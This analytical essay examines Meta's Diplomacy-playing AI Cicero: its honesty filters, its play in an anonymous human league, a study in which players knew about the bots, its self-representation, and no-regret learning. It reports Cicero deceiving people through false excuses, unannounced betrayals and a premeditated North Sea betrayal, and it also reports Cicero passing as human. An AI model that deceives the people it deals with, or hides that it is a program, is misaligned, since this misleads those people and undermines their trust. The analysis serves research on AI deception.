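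The excuse was false, since Cicero had received the message and used it in planning. But neither filter was designed to catch a false statement about the past. The correspondence filter only checks whether a message fits Cicero's planned move for this turn, and an apology for last turn can fit almost any move. The value filter might even favour the apology, because a reader who accepts it is more likely to cooperate. Cicero could have copied the excuse from people and kept using it because the filters didn't block it, without needing to work out that it would repair its reputation.

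### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. After examining records of its games, Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023).

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their definition depends on behaviour, so a system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. The developers instead compared Cicero's messages with its plans at the time it wrote them. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy Playing AI*, a forum post, quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that its messages always match the moves it currently plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero,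 wrote in the team's public question session, posted under the name MetaAI_Official, that it only ever "lied" by accident, when it meant what it wrote and then changed its plan.

Changes of plan can explain many of the broken promises. In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and nothing required it to tell a player that an earlier promise no longer held. The player might find out only when everyone revealed their orders. For this reason, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues distinguished broken commitments from lies in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found Cicero less deceptive than the people it played.

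The most serious case Park and colleagues report is harder to explain in this way. Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, which would hurt England. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made its promise to England.

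Cicero's design allows other explanations. In these fast games, a separate machine independently handled the conversation with each player, so the one writing to England may have used a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The correspondence filter also missed about a third of contradictions in testing. It compared each message with Cicero's orders for the current turn, so it might not reject a promise about what France would do if someone attacked later. The order of the messages is consistent with a deliberate plot and with any of these failures. England was misled whatever the cause, and under Park and colleagues' definition the cause matters less than whether such cases form a pattern. Their evidence of a pattern is limited, because they give striking examples but don't measure how often Cicero misled people.

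Park and colleagues' other well-known example is an excuse Cicero gave after its connection failed for ten minutes. When it came back and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have made the player trust it more. But Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed that the model tended to invent details about a personal life, because players often chat about theirs, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The girlfriend excuse seems to be the same kind of imitation, with no plan behind it, though it was still false and the player had no reason to doubt it.

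In a forum comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy Playing AI*, Gwern argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Suppose Cicero can choose between two plans and would describe either one honestly. If its planner tends to prefer the one that later makes a betrayal profitable, Cicero will keep betraying its allies, even though every message was true when sent. The post points out that the language model took no part in self-play, so it could not have learned there which messages lead to profitable betrayals. But the planner did learn from self-play, and the post suggests it could have picked up deceptive habits in how it chooses and drops plans.

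Jonathan May, a co-author of the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, doubts that the messages had much to do with the plans. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, May calls what Cicero wrote over a game "garbage", made up of things that Diplomacy players have said before. This seems too strong for single messages, since the experts judged that 93% of them fitted the plan. It is more plausible for a whole game, in which the plan kept changing and earlier messages went out of date.

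The developers' description of Cicero as "largely honest" is most accurate for its messages about its next move. They built it to state its real plan, and the filters removed many of the messages that didn't. The description is less accurate once silences, false excuses and unannounced changes of plan are included, which are also ways human Diplomacy players mislead one another. In the original paper, the developers admit that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans, but they report none of the cases that Park and colleagues found. Another forum post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, criticises this omission.

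### Trust beyond the current turn

Cicero judged each message only by how it would change the players' moves on the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game.

This was partly because Cicero estimated how well it would do from a given position using a network that received the board and the recent orders but none of the messages. If the units and orders were the same, the network gave France the same prospects whether England trusted France or had just caught it in a lie.

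Cicero could detect that it had already lost another player's trust. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce, and England replies that it can't trust France after being attacked all game. Cicero then predicts a 90% chance that England will attack, and keeps its armies on the coast. But it couldn't account for such a loss in advance. In the earlier example, France had kept seven promises out of ten and lost England's support by breaking one more. Cicero could estimate what France would gain this turn by breaking the promise, but not how much losing that support would harm France later.

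This seems to be one reason why the developers made Cicero honest. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, as saying that they abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation. A player who can't estimate that harm may do better by not lying, and Goff's impression was that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest. The rule about stating its real plan therefore partly made up for its lack of a model of its own reputation. But the rule didn't cover the excuse about the missed message, which Cicero could keep using after the other player had stopped believing it.

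## How did human players see Cicero, and did it matter?

In 2022, Meta entered Cicero in an online league without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Cicero scored well, and hardly anyone seems to have suspected it. In a later study, people knew that some of their opponents were bots. They marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its commitments less often than the human players did.

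### Forty anonymous games

Cicero played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 on webDiplomacy.net, the website its training games came from. In each game, it played against six people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the game ended after its eighth year.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the six other players in each game split the rest of the score. An equal share would be 14.3%, so Cicero got about 1.8 times that.

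Nine people had higher averages than Cicero, but six of them played only once. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Cicero's average is uncertain because it played only 40 games. Diplodocus, the earlier no-press program, had a standard error of 4 percentage points after 50 games against people, and Cicero's was probably similar. The results therefore show that Cicero was better than the league's average player, but not how it compared with the best. Some of its opponents may have been casual players, since 37 of the 82 played only one game.

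Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the games showed that a player thought they were facing a program. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but other players in the league still did not detect it. The researchers conclude that Cicero passed as a human. The lack of messages is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a player who suspected a bot had little reason to tell an opponent, and nobody asked players for their guesses during the games.

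The game format probably helped Cicero. Its messages sometimes contradicted its plans or the state of the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues think players overlooked this because they had little time and people make similar mistakes. The website also hid usernames during games, so players could not recognise Cicero from an earlier game and hold a broken promise against it.

### Why Meta did not tell the players

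The website tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include bots, but Meta did not tell players which games Cicero was in. After the trial, Meta informed everyone who had played against Cicero and asked for their consent to publish the conversations.

Meta's researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected that telling players about the bot would distort the results, because players would look for it and then be biased for or against cooperating with it. In an earlier no-press trial, several players said they had tried to identify the program to attack it, though they often couldn't tell it apart from the human players.

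Players may have good strategic reasons to attack a bot, even if they have nothing against bots. At the start of a game, a player often has no strong reason to attack one neighbour rather than another, but an attack works better if several players choose the same target. If everyone knows that France is a bot, France is an easy target to agree on. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues call this a simple way to "break the symmetry" between players, and give it as a reason for keeping that tournament anonymous. Participants knew that every game included one bot, but not which player it was. Diplodocus still did very well, so a bot can apparently cope with players knowing it is there, as long as they can't identify it.

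The league score therefore measures how well Cicero does when people think it is human. It might have done much worse with the same moves and messages if the other players had known it was a program, but Meta did not test this.

### Playing against known bots

Wongkamjan and colleagues came closer to testing it. They ran 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats, 99 of 168 across all games. Turns lasted ten minutes. The players knew beforehand that they would face a bot, and they guessed during each game which of their opponents were programs. They also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

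Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Since they held three to five seats in each game, they would have won about 14 if they had played no better than the human players. The human players also had little chance to unite against the bots, because the bots usually outnumbered them.

To measure how well people identified Cicero, the researchers used the F-score. It combines precision, the share of suspected players who really were Cicero, with recall, the share of Cicero's seats that people suspected:

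F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Players' average score for identifying Cicero, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly, and that it no longer passes as human once they know such programs exist.

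These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the opponents were Cicero. In a game with three people, each person has six opponents, four of them Cicero. Labeling all six as bots would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, for an F-score of 0.8. Tossing a coin for each opponent would give about 0.57. The average therefore rose from roughly the coin-toss score to roughly the score for labeling everyone a bot.

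People may have learned to recognise Cicero, or they may have become more willing to call any opponent a bot. The F-score can't distinguish between these, because it doesn't count the humans they correctly recognised as human. The players weren't very confident. Of 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

### Less trusted and less persuasive

People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages (273), compared with about 2% of those to other people (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

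Human players were bad at judging who was lying. They caught only five of the 45 lies they told one another. To compare people's honesty with Cicero's, the researchers used software that extracted promised moves from the messages and checked them against the final orders.

Players entered their planned orders before each round of talks so that researchers could compare them with the final orders and measure persuasion. If Germany planned to move to the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany then ordered the move to Sweden, that counted as successful persuasion. About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero were attempts to persuade.

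| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a commitment the sender broke |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than human players did, but it was only about half as successful as they were at persuading people. The figures for broken commitments come from software and are rough. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the cases the software had flagged were real, and it had missed almost 30% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect when a player promised a general alliance and then attacked.

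Cicero may have been less persuasive because its messages were worse, or because people who knew there were bots in the game distrusted players they thought were bots. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of people who didn't know about the bots. Cicero's design may also explain part of the gap. Cicero asked only for moves the recipient was already fairly likely to make, and a move the recipient had already planned does not count as persuasion.

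PC Gamer's *Now Zuckerberg's building AIs to destroy us meatbags in grand strategy games* quotes Meta's earlier, more positive claim that people "often favored working with Cicero over other human participants". The players in the later study did not seem to feel this way. In the survey, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to do so with other players. But these players knew about the bots, unlike the players in Meta's league.

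### Did talking get Cicero more support?

The league games are a more direct test of how well people worked with Cicero. Support has to match the other player's order, as in the attack on Holland. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often Cicero supported a move that another player actually made, or another player supported a move that Cicero made. They also calculated the orders Cicero would have given before any talk that turn, and the orders the stronger version of Diplodocus would have given without reading any messages.

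| Whose orders | Matching supports per game | Supports that changed the result, per game |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before talking | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| People in the same games | 3.5 | 1.7 |

After talking, Cicero had about 25% more matching supports than the orders it had planned beforehand would have given it. Human players still coordinated better than Cicero did, so it is doubtful that they generally preferred working with it, even when they thought it was human.

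This comparison probably misses some of the effect of talking, because only Cicero's orders differ between the first two rows. Both rows use the orders the other players wrote after talking to Cicero. If Cicero planned an attack from the start and then persuaded England to support it, that support counts in both rows.

Better coordination should help a player win, but these counts don't measure how much it added to Cicero's score. To estimate this, Bakhtin and colleagues ran more of the simulated games described earlier. They changed only one player, whose opponents were either six imitators of human play or six copies of Cicero. An equal share of the points is again 14.3%.

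| The single player | Average score against six imitators | Average score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with position values learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it received | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| A program that only imitated people | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against the imitators, messages mattered slightly more than planning. Cicero scored 21 points less without messages, and replacing it with an imitator that could send messages lowered the score by 18. Against copies of Cicero, planning mattered more. Removing messages lowered the score by 4 points, while replacing Cicero with an imitator lowered it by 10.

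People probably fall somewhere between the imitators and the copies of Cicero. The imitators were unrealistically easy to win over with friendly messages. Removing the intents raised Cicero's score against them slightly, to 35.5%, because more messages got through. Copies of Cicero are harder to influence, but unlike strangers at a real board, they share Cicero's way of predicting the other players.

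A good planner's results can depend heavily on whether the other players are talking. The stronger version of Diplodocus averaged 27% against people in no-press games, but scored 11% in games against six imitators that did send messages. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the opponents were different, but an expert who reviewed its no-press games had also predicted that its uncooperative style "will not hold up in press games".

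### Does it matter what the messages say?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. In 60 games, the three talked normally. In another 60, they could send only messages about specific game actions, such as a move or an offer of support. In the last 60, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

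The copies that sent only messages about game actions did best, but they finished with only 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so there may have been no effect. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.6. Wongkamjan and colleagues see this as support for their view that Cicero wins through tactics and that its communication plays no clear role.

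But a weak player would probably also do better with France than with Russia, so the advantage of playing France does not measure tactical skill. The figure of 0.2 also compares meaningful messages with random ones, not with silence, so it would not include any benefit of just being in contact. And a random message that would puzzle or annoy a person might have little effect on a copy of Cicero.

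Another experiment, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by using it to advise 41 players in 12 games. On each turn, each player randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained the most supply centres when they got both. They did slightly better than usual with moves alone and worse than usual with messages alone.

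This suggests that Cicero's messages are useful mainly when the player also has the plan behind them, which fits how Cicero was built. But the evidence is thin, because the effects were small and players rarely used the suggested messages. Beginners accepted 6% of them and experienced players 3%, while beginners accepted a third of the suggested moves.

*on the diplomacy ai*, a forum post about Cicero's league results, explains why the amount Cicero wrote might matter more than the content. People playing online have limited time for six conversations, so a long reply signals interest in an alliance. They also tend to write less to players they are about to attack. Cicero could answer all six opponents in detail throughout the game and so seem like a promising ally to each. The post also points out that Cicero's habit of stating its real plan would be easy to exploit for anyone who knew about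 it and asked every turn, but nobody in the anonymous league knew to do this.

Wongkamjan and colleagues disagree with the post about Cicero's strategy. Judging from one sample game, the post's author found Cicero mediocre at tactics and poor at longer-term strategy, and credited much of its success to short turns and anonymity. Commenters objected that related programs had already played two-player Diplomacy at a superhuman level. The simulations somewhat support the commenters, since Cicero did much worse when the researchers weakened its planning.

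The results suggest that Cicero needed to talk to get help from other players, but that its planning determined how much it gained from that help. In the simulations, a silent player among talkative ones did badly, however well it planned. Once Cicero was talking, there is little sign that better messages would have won it many more points. This would explain how it could score well in the league even though it coordinated less than the people it played and, in the later study, was less persuasive than they were.

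Nobody has compared a talking Cicero with a silent one in games against people, and this is the main gap in the evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a partial test of 5 to 10 games in which Cicero could send people only messages about specific game actions. Games with longer turns would also be a useful test, because players would have time to question a promise that didn't fit the board or an earlier message. The results so far apply to a 2022 program with a small language model, and newer models that write more persuasively might gain more from talking.

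## What did Cicero represent about itself, and did it need to know it was a machine?

Cicero did well in a league where the other players thought it was a person. To play, it had to track which power it was playing and what each opponent expected that power to do. None of its parts stored the fact that it was a program, but its developers knew this and used that knowledge when they built it.

### What each part of Cicero represented

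Bakhtin and colleagues list every network in Cicero and the information each one received. The table below shows whether each main part had the kinds of self-knowledge described earlier: the seat, how others see the player, and the player's nature.

| Part of Cicero | Its seat | How others see it | Its nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, which writes messages | Yes | Nothing explicit | No |
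| Scheduler, which determines whom to write to | Yes | Nothing explicit | No |
| Anchor policy, which learned from human games to predict orders from conversations | Yes | Yes, as a prediction of Cicero's own orders | No |
| Planner, which chooses Cicero's orders | Yes | Yes, as the policy that others respond to | No |
| Value filter, which rejects harmful messages | Yes | Yes, through the planner | No |
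| Value network, which estimates final scores | No | No | No |

Cicero's language model received a line of text describing the player it was writing for. In one sample input, the player is Turkey, has a rating of 5 and is in an anonymous game with one-day (1,440-minute) turns. The line has no entry for whether the player is a person or a program. The anonymity entry comes closest to describing how others see the player, since other players in an anonymous game can't connect the player with earlier games.

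Cicero's value network had no input identifying which power Cicero was playing. Its inputs were details of each of the board's 81 locations, such as which power owned the unit there, plus recent orders, the season, the year and the scoring system. From these it predicted the final scores of all seven powers, and the planner used the predicted score for Cicero's power.

Cicero's anchor policy and planner modeled how other players saw it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that, for each opponent, Cicero used its conversation with that opponent to predict both players' orders. If Cicero, playing Italy, discussed a move to Venice with Austria, this changed the prediction it used for Austria but not the one for France, because France hadn't seen the messages. Cicero could therefore have six different predictions of its own orders, one for each opponent, while planning a single set of orders that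 might match none of them.

Like Diplodocus, the planner modeled opponents as unsure how closely Cicero would stick to ordinary human play. One of the possible types, a player who mostly looks for the best move, might describe a program's orders quite well. But the planner had no way to represent that people might treat a player differently because it was a program.

Cicero had no special access to its own commitments when it made these predictions. The network inferred them from the conversation, as a stranger might, and could get them wrong. In one position, a network that only imitated people gave a 94% chance that England, the power it was playing, would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the network now put the chance of a convoy to Belgium at 85%. Bakhtin and colleagues say that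 Cicero's planner removes this weakness. The planner considers whether the move would be good for England, but never checks whether England had agreed to it.

Cicero also kept no lasting record of its reputation. The networks that read conversations could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the description of the board. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so late in a game some of the older messages probably no longer fit. It had no separate score for how much each player trusted it, and its networks received nothing from earlier games.

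### What the developers added

The developers also added a list of roughly 100 words and phrases to block in Cicero's messages. They compiled it from self-play messages that weren't based on any information Cicero had. Their examples include "timezone", "previous game" and "internet".

Bakhtin and colleagues describe the list as a way to stop Cicero from making things up, not as a disguise. But unlike Cicero, a human player could have talked about these topics truthfully, so the list depended on a fact about Cicero's nature that the developers knew and Cicero did not represent. The list probably had little effect on most conversations. It caught only 10 messages in a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones, and it didn't stop the excuse about the girlfriend.

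The developers also knew which mistakes language models tend to make. Theirs often miscounted units by one or two and struggled to explain the reasons for a plan. Some of the classifiers that filtered out nonsense therefore looked for errors in numbers, reasons or negations such as "can't". The developers made examples of bad messages by hiding about half the words of a human message and having a weaker language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The classifiers learned to distinguish these messages from the originals.

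This was the closest Cicero came to telling people and programs apart. But the classifiers evaluated one message at a time, and Cicero used their output only to discard messages, not to draw conclusions about the player sending them.

The developers gave Cicero extra help with its first message of a game, when it had no conversation to continue. Diplomacy experts wrote a set of friendly opening messages. Cicero's software picked two at random and inserted them into the record as if Cicero had already sent them to other players, so the record of what Cicero had written was partly false. The language model then continued in the same style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the version written with this help 73% of the time.

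The developers' discussion of timing is the clearest sign that they were thinking about exposure. They warn that "an unnatural cadence of messages" might reveal that Cicero was not human. They trained the scheduler on how long people wait before writing, but couldn't use the waiting times it predicted. The website's records didn't show when each turn began and ended, so the scheduler often planned messages for just before the deadline or even after it. In the league, Cicero used the scheduler only to decide whether to write. It then sent the message once it had finished planning and writing, or after 15 seconds if it finished sooner. People don't write at fixed intervals, but generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and this variation may have made the pattern harder to notice.

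Most of these measures were meant to improve the messages, so it would be misleading to call them all a disguise. The developers did more to help Cicero pass as human by entering it in the league without telling the other players.

### Predicting how people treat a person

In the games Cicero learned from, people were mostly reacting to other people. Cicero therefore predicted how its opponents would treat a human player who had made the same moves and sent the same messages. This was the right thing to predict in the league, because the opponents believed they were playing a person.

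Suppose Cicero is playing France and has asked England to support an attack on Burgundy. The attack is worth 2 with English support and nothing without it, and France also has a safe move worth 1. Cicero estimates from human games that there is a 60% chance England will help. The attack is then worth 1.2 on average, so France should attack. But if England thinks France is a bot, the chance might be only 30%. The attack would then be worth 0.6 on average, so France should play safe.

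The right estimate depends on what England believes France is, whether or not England is correct. It should be 60% if England takes France for a person and 30% if England suspects a program. A program that represented itself as a machine, and wrongly predicted England's moves as if England knew this, would play safe and lose 0.2 on average compared with a program that didn't represent what it was.

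A more careful program could know that it was a program and that England didn't know this. It would then also choose the attack, but this knowledge would only bring it to the 60% estimate that Cicero gets directly from human games.

A player can therefore be right about how others see it without representing what it is, and vice versa. Cicero didn't represent what it was or have to work out that it was passing for human. It was still right about how others saw it because its developers trained it on games between people and didn't tell its opponents that it was a program.

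The evidence that Cicero was right about how others saw it is indirect. Its score and the extra support it received after talking suggest its predictions were good enough to be useful. But the published results don't include what opponents expected Cicero to do, so we can't compare those expectations with Cicero's predictions of its own orders.

### Does a seat count as a self?

One objection is that none of this is self-representation. The code that predicts England's orders also predicts France's, and with a different label Cicero would have played England. On this view, France is one of seven players in the calculation, and only our interpretation makes it Cicero's "self".

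Two philosophy papers from 1979 help to answer this. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry argues that "I" is essential here, because replacing it with a name or description of him would leave his change in behaviour unexplained. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

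Perry then imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees his own reflection, takes it for another shopper and thinks "he is making a mess". This belief is true and about the right person, but it makes him walk faster to catch up.

Cicero's predictions of its own orders are like the case of the shopper in the mirror. When Cicero plays France, the network predicts France's orders in the same way as England's, even though France is the power Cicero controls. The objection would be right if Cicero had done nothing more with France.

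But Cicero treated one seat differently when it chose its orders. For the other six powers it calculated probabilities. For its own, it considered the possible sets of orders and submitted the one with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log(probability under the anchor policy).

The expected score is for Cicero's own power. The other term is small and makes Cicero prefer orders that fit its conversations when several options are about equally good. Cicero's prediction for England did not directly affect the English units, but the orders it chose for France moved the French ones. This corresponds to the moment when Perry stops chasing the shopper and looks in his own cart.

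It doesn't matter that the same code could do this for any seat. Perry points out that people who think "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same kind of mental state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. We should therefore expect a program's version of "I" to work for Turkey as well as for France.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains such beliefs as ascribing a property to oneself. In an example he takes from Perry, a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's state of mind could match Hume's in every relevant way. Both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it, so Heimson's belief is false.

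Two copies of Cicero could differ in the same way. Suppose both have the label "France", but someone has mistakenly connected one to Turkey's account. Both calculate the same orders, so the copy on Turkey's account sends orders for units it doesn't control. The label can be right or wrong about the player that uses it, which is a good reason to count it as a representation of the player and not just part of the description of the board.

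Lewis includes relations to other things among the properties that people can ascribe to themselves, so his account covers everything in the table above. Commanding the French units, being expected by England to enter the Channel, and being a computer program are all properties, and a player could ascribe any one of them to itself without the others. Cicero in effect ascribed the seat to itself, along with some of the expectations that came with it. It did not ascribe to itself being a program or being a person, although it often wrote as a person would.

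The seat is also separate from the hardware. In the league, some machines handled Cicero's separate conversations and another updated its orders, all for the same power. A correct description of Cicero would have to mention these machines, but playing France did not require that description.

Philosophers still disagree about whether indexicals are essential in this way. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some are, at least in the sense he originally meant. A sceptic could accept this for people and still doubt that it applies to Cicero. France was Cicero's own seat partly because its software sent the orders to France's account, and it is debatable whether a connection like that represents anything.

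*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) describes a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. He no longer knows who he is, but if he is thirsty he can still pick up a glass and drink from it. Perry distinguishes this more primitive self-knowledge from knowing who one is. The case suggests that Cicero may have needed little self-knowledge to play. Its knowledge of its seat was at most of the primitive kind, which was enough for it to move the right units but did not include what sort of thing it was.

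### What if the other players knew?

Laws may prevent a program that negotiates with people from passing as human. Bakhtin and colleagues mention a California law that requires bots to identify themselves in some commercial and political uses, and Park and colleagues want broader laws that would make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. Under such rules, people would treat the program as a bot from the first message.

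Cicero's predictions would then be less accurate. In the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people who knew that some opponents were bots lied more often to Cicero than to one another, and were harder for Cicero to persuade. A network trained on games between people would predict more honesty and cooperation than Cicero got. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the person playing Italy, who deceptively replied "Of course!" Cicero could still win such games, but it would be worse at predicting whom it could trust.

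The simplest remedy would be to add an input for whether the other players treat a player as a bot. The networks already accepted similar inputs, such as the player's rating. The new input should be on for a person whom everyone suspects of being a bot and off for a program that nobody suspects. Because it would describe only how others see the player, Cicero would still not need to represent what it was.

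But the networks would have to learn what the setting means. They could learn the effect of a player's rating because the training games included players with every rating. Those games contained little or no evidence of how people treat a known bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected 5,151 messages from people to Cicero, a tiny fraction of the number in the original data. This might be enough to adjust a network that had already learned the game, but the messages all come from games with several copies of Cicero.

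A single setting would also be too crude. England might be sure that France is a bot while Turkey has never thought about it, so Cicero would need an estimate for each opponent. This would fit its design, since it already made a separate prediction for each of them. Keeping the estimates up to date would be harder. Players in the study changed their guesses during the game, and Cicero would have had to detect this from messages such as a pointed question about a message that contradicted an earlier one.

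Opponents can also share their suspicions in conversations that Cicero doesn't see. To allow for other players' private agreements, Cicero used patterns from a network whose only input was the board. That network had trained through self-play, in which no seat was marked as a bot. If Cicero played France, and England and Germany agreed to attack it because it was a bot, Cicero would probably underestimate the chance of a joint attack. The value network wouldn't account for this risk either, because its only inputs were the board and the orders.

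To choose moves, Cicero would probably need to know only how other players see it, provided that all these networks received that information and had suitable games to learn from. Knowing that it was a program might help Cicero guess which of its mistakes had raised suspicion. But with enough games against suspicious people, it could also learn that players cooperate less after such mistakes, without learning why.

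If England asked Cicero whether it was a bot, the game setting would not help it answer truthfully. Its language model would write what a person might write, probably a denial or a joke. The filters would probably let a denial through, as they did with Cicero's false excuses. The true answer depends on whether the player is a program, whatever England believes. To answer truthfully, Cicero would have to represent that it was a program, or its developers would have to write the answer for it.

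## Can a system learn to play well without modelling how it is seen?

Cicero's developers built its planner to calculate what other players expected of it. A simpler program could skip this step, try its options many times, and choose more often the ones that score well. In some games, such a program provably achieves, on average, the best score any player can guarantee, even against an opponent who understands it perfectly. This is the best argument against the claim that a player needs a model of how others see it.

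### Learning from payoffs alone

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, round after round. The first scores a point when the choices match, and the second when they differ. The first player is a program that follows a learning rule called Hedge. It gives each option a starting weight of 1 and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it doubles the weight of the option that would have won.

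If the second player chooses heads twice and then tails twice, the probabilities match those in an example from Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

| Round | Weights (heads : tails) | Program's chance of heads | Opponent's choice | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 : 1 | 4/5 | Tails | 1/5 |
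| 4 | 4 : 2 | 2/3 | Tails | 1/3 |

The program's expected total score is 1.7. Choosing heads every time would have scored 2, and so would choosing tails every time. The program's regret is the score of the best single option in hindsight minus its own expected score, which here is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

Doubling the weights is too abrupt for a long game. With *k* options, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline multiplies the winner's weight by 1 + √(ln *k* / *n*) instead. The expected regret per round is then at most

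2 × √(ln *k* / *n*).

With two options, this is about 0.17 for 100 rounds and 0.017 for 10,000.

The limit holds whatever the opponent does. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, even let the opponent know the program's exact probabilities before each choice, but not the result of the random draw. The program must choose randomly, because an opponent who knew that it always picked the option with the best record could beat it every round.

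In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides also leads to an equilibrium. Suppose the first player averages *g* points per round and neither player's regret exceeds *δ* per round. No single option would have earned the first player more than *g* + *δ* against the second player's average play. Likewise, no single option would have let the second player hold the first below *g* − *δ* against the first player's average play. If both adopt their average play as a policy, neither can therefore gain more than 2*δ* by changing. MacQueen (2023) gives a short proof in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*. As *δ* shrinks, the average policies approach an equilibrium, although the choices in individual rounds may keep swinging back and forth.

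Each player needs to know only how well its own options would have done, and neither has to model the other's beliefs. Superhuman poker programs have used methods of this kind.

### Low regret can still mean bad play

In other games, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have done better by sticking to a single option throughout. This condition still allows some plainly bad play.

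Suppose France and England each send a fleet through one of two sea provinces, north or south. If they choose the same province, they block each other and both lose 2 points. Otherwise neither loses anything. Each can also make either move wastefully, in which case it loses an extra 0.5 points whatever the other does. Now suppose France wastefully goes north while England wastefully goes south, and they swap directions every turn.

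France loses 0.5 per turn. If it had always gone north without the waste, it would have met England half the time and lost 1 per turn on average. France therefore has no regret, even though it could have done better on every turn by making the same move without the waste.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that learners can end up like this by constructing no-regret learning rules that settle on patterns in which players use only options that are worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. A stricter measure, swap regret, would detect France's waste because it measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one option with another every time the first was used. But Piliouras and colleagues show that play can remain chaotic even when swap regret falls as fast as possible.

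Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled, as Hedge is, if it may use the player's own payoffs and what the others are doing, but not the others' payoffs.

One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

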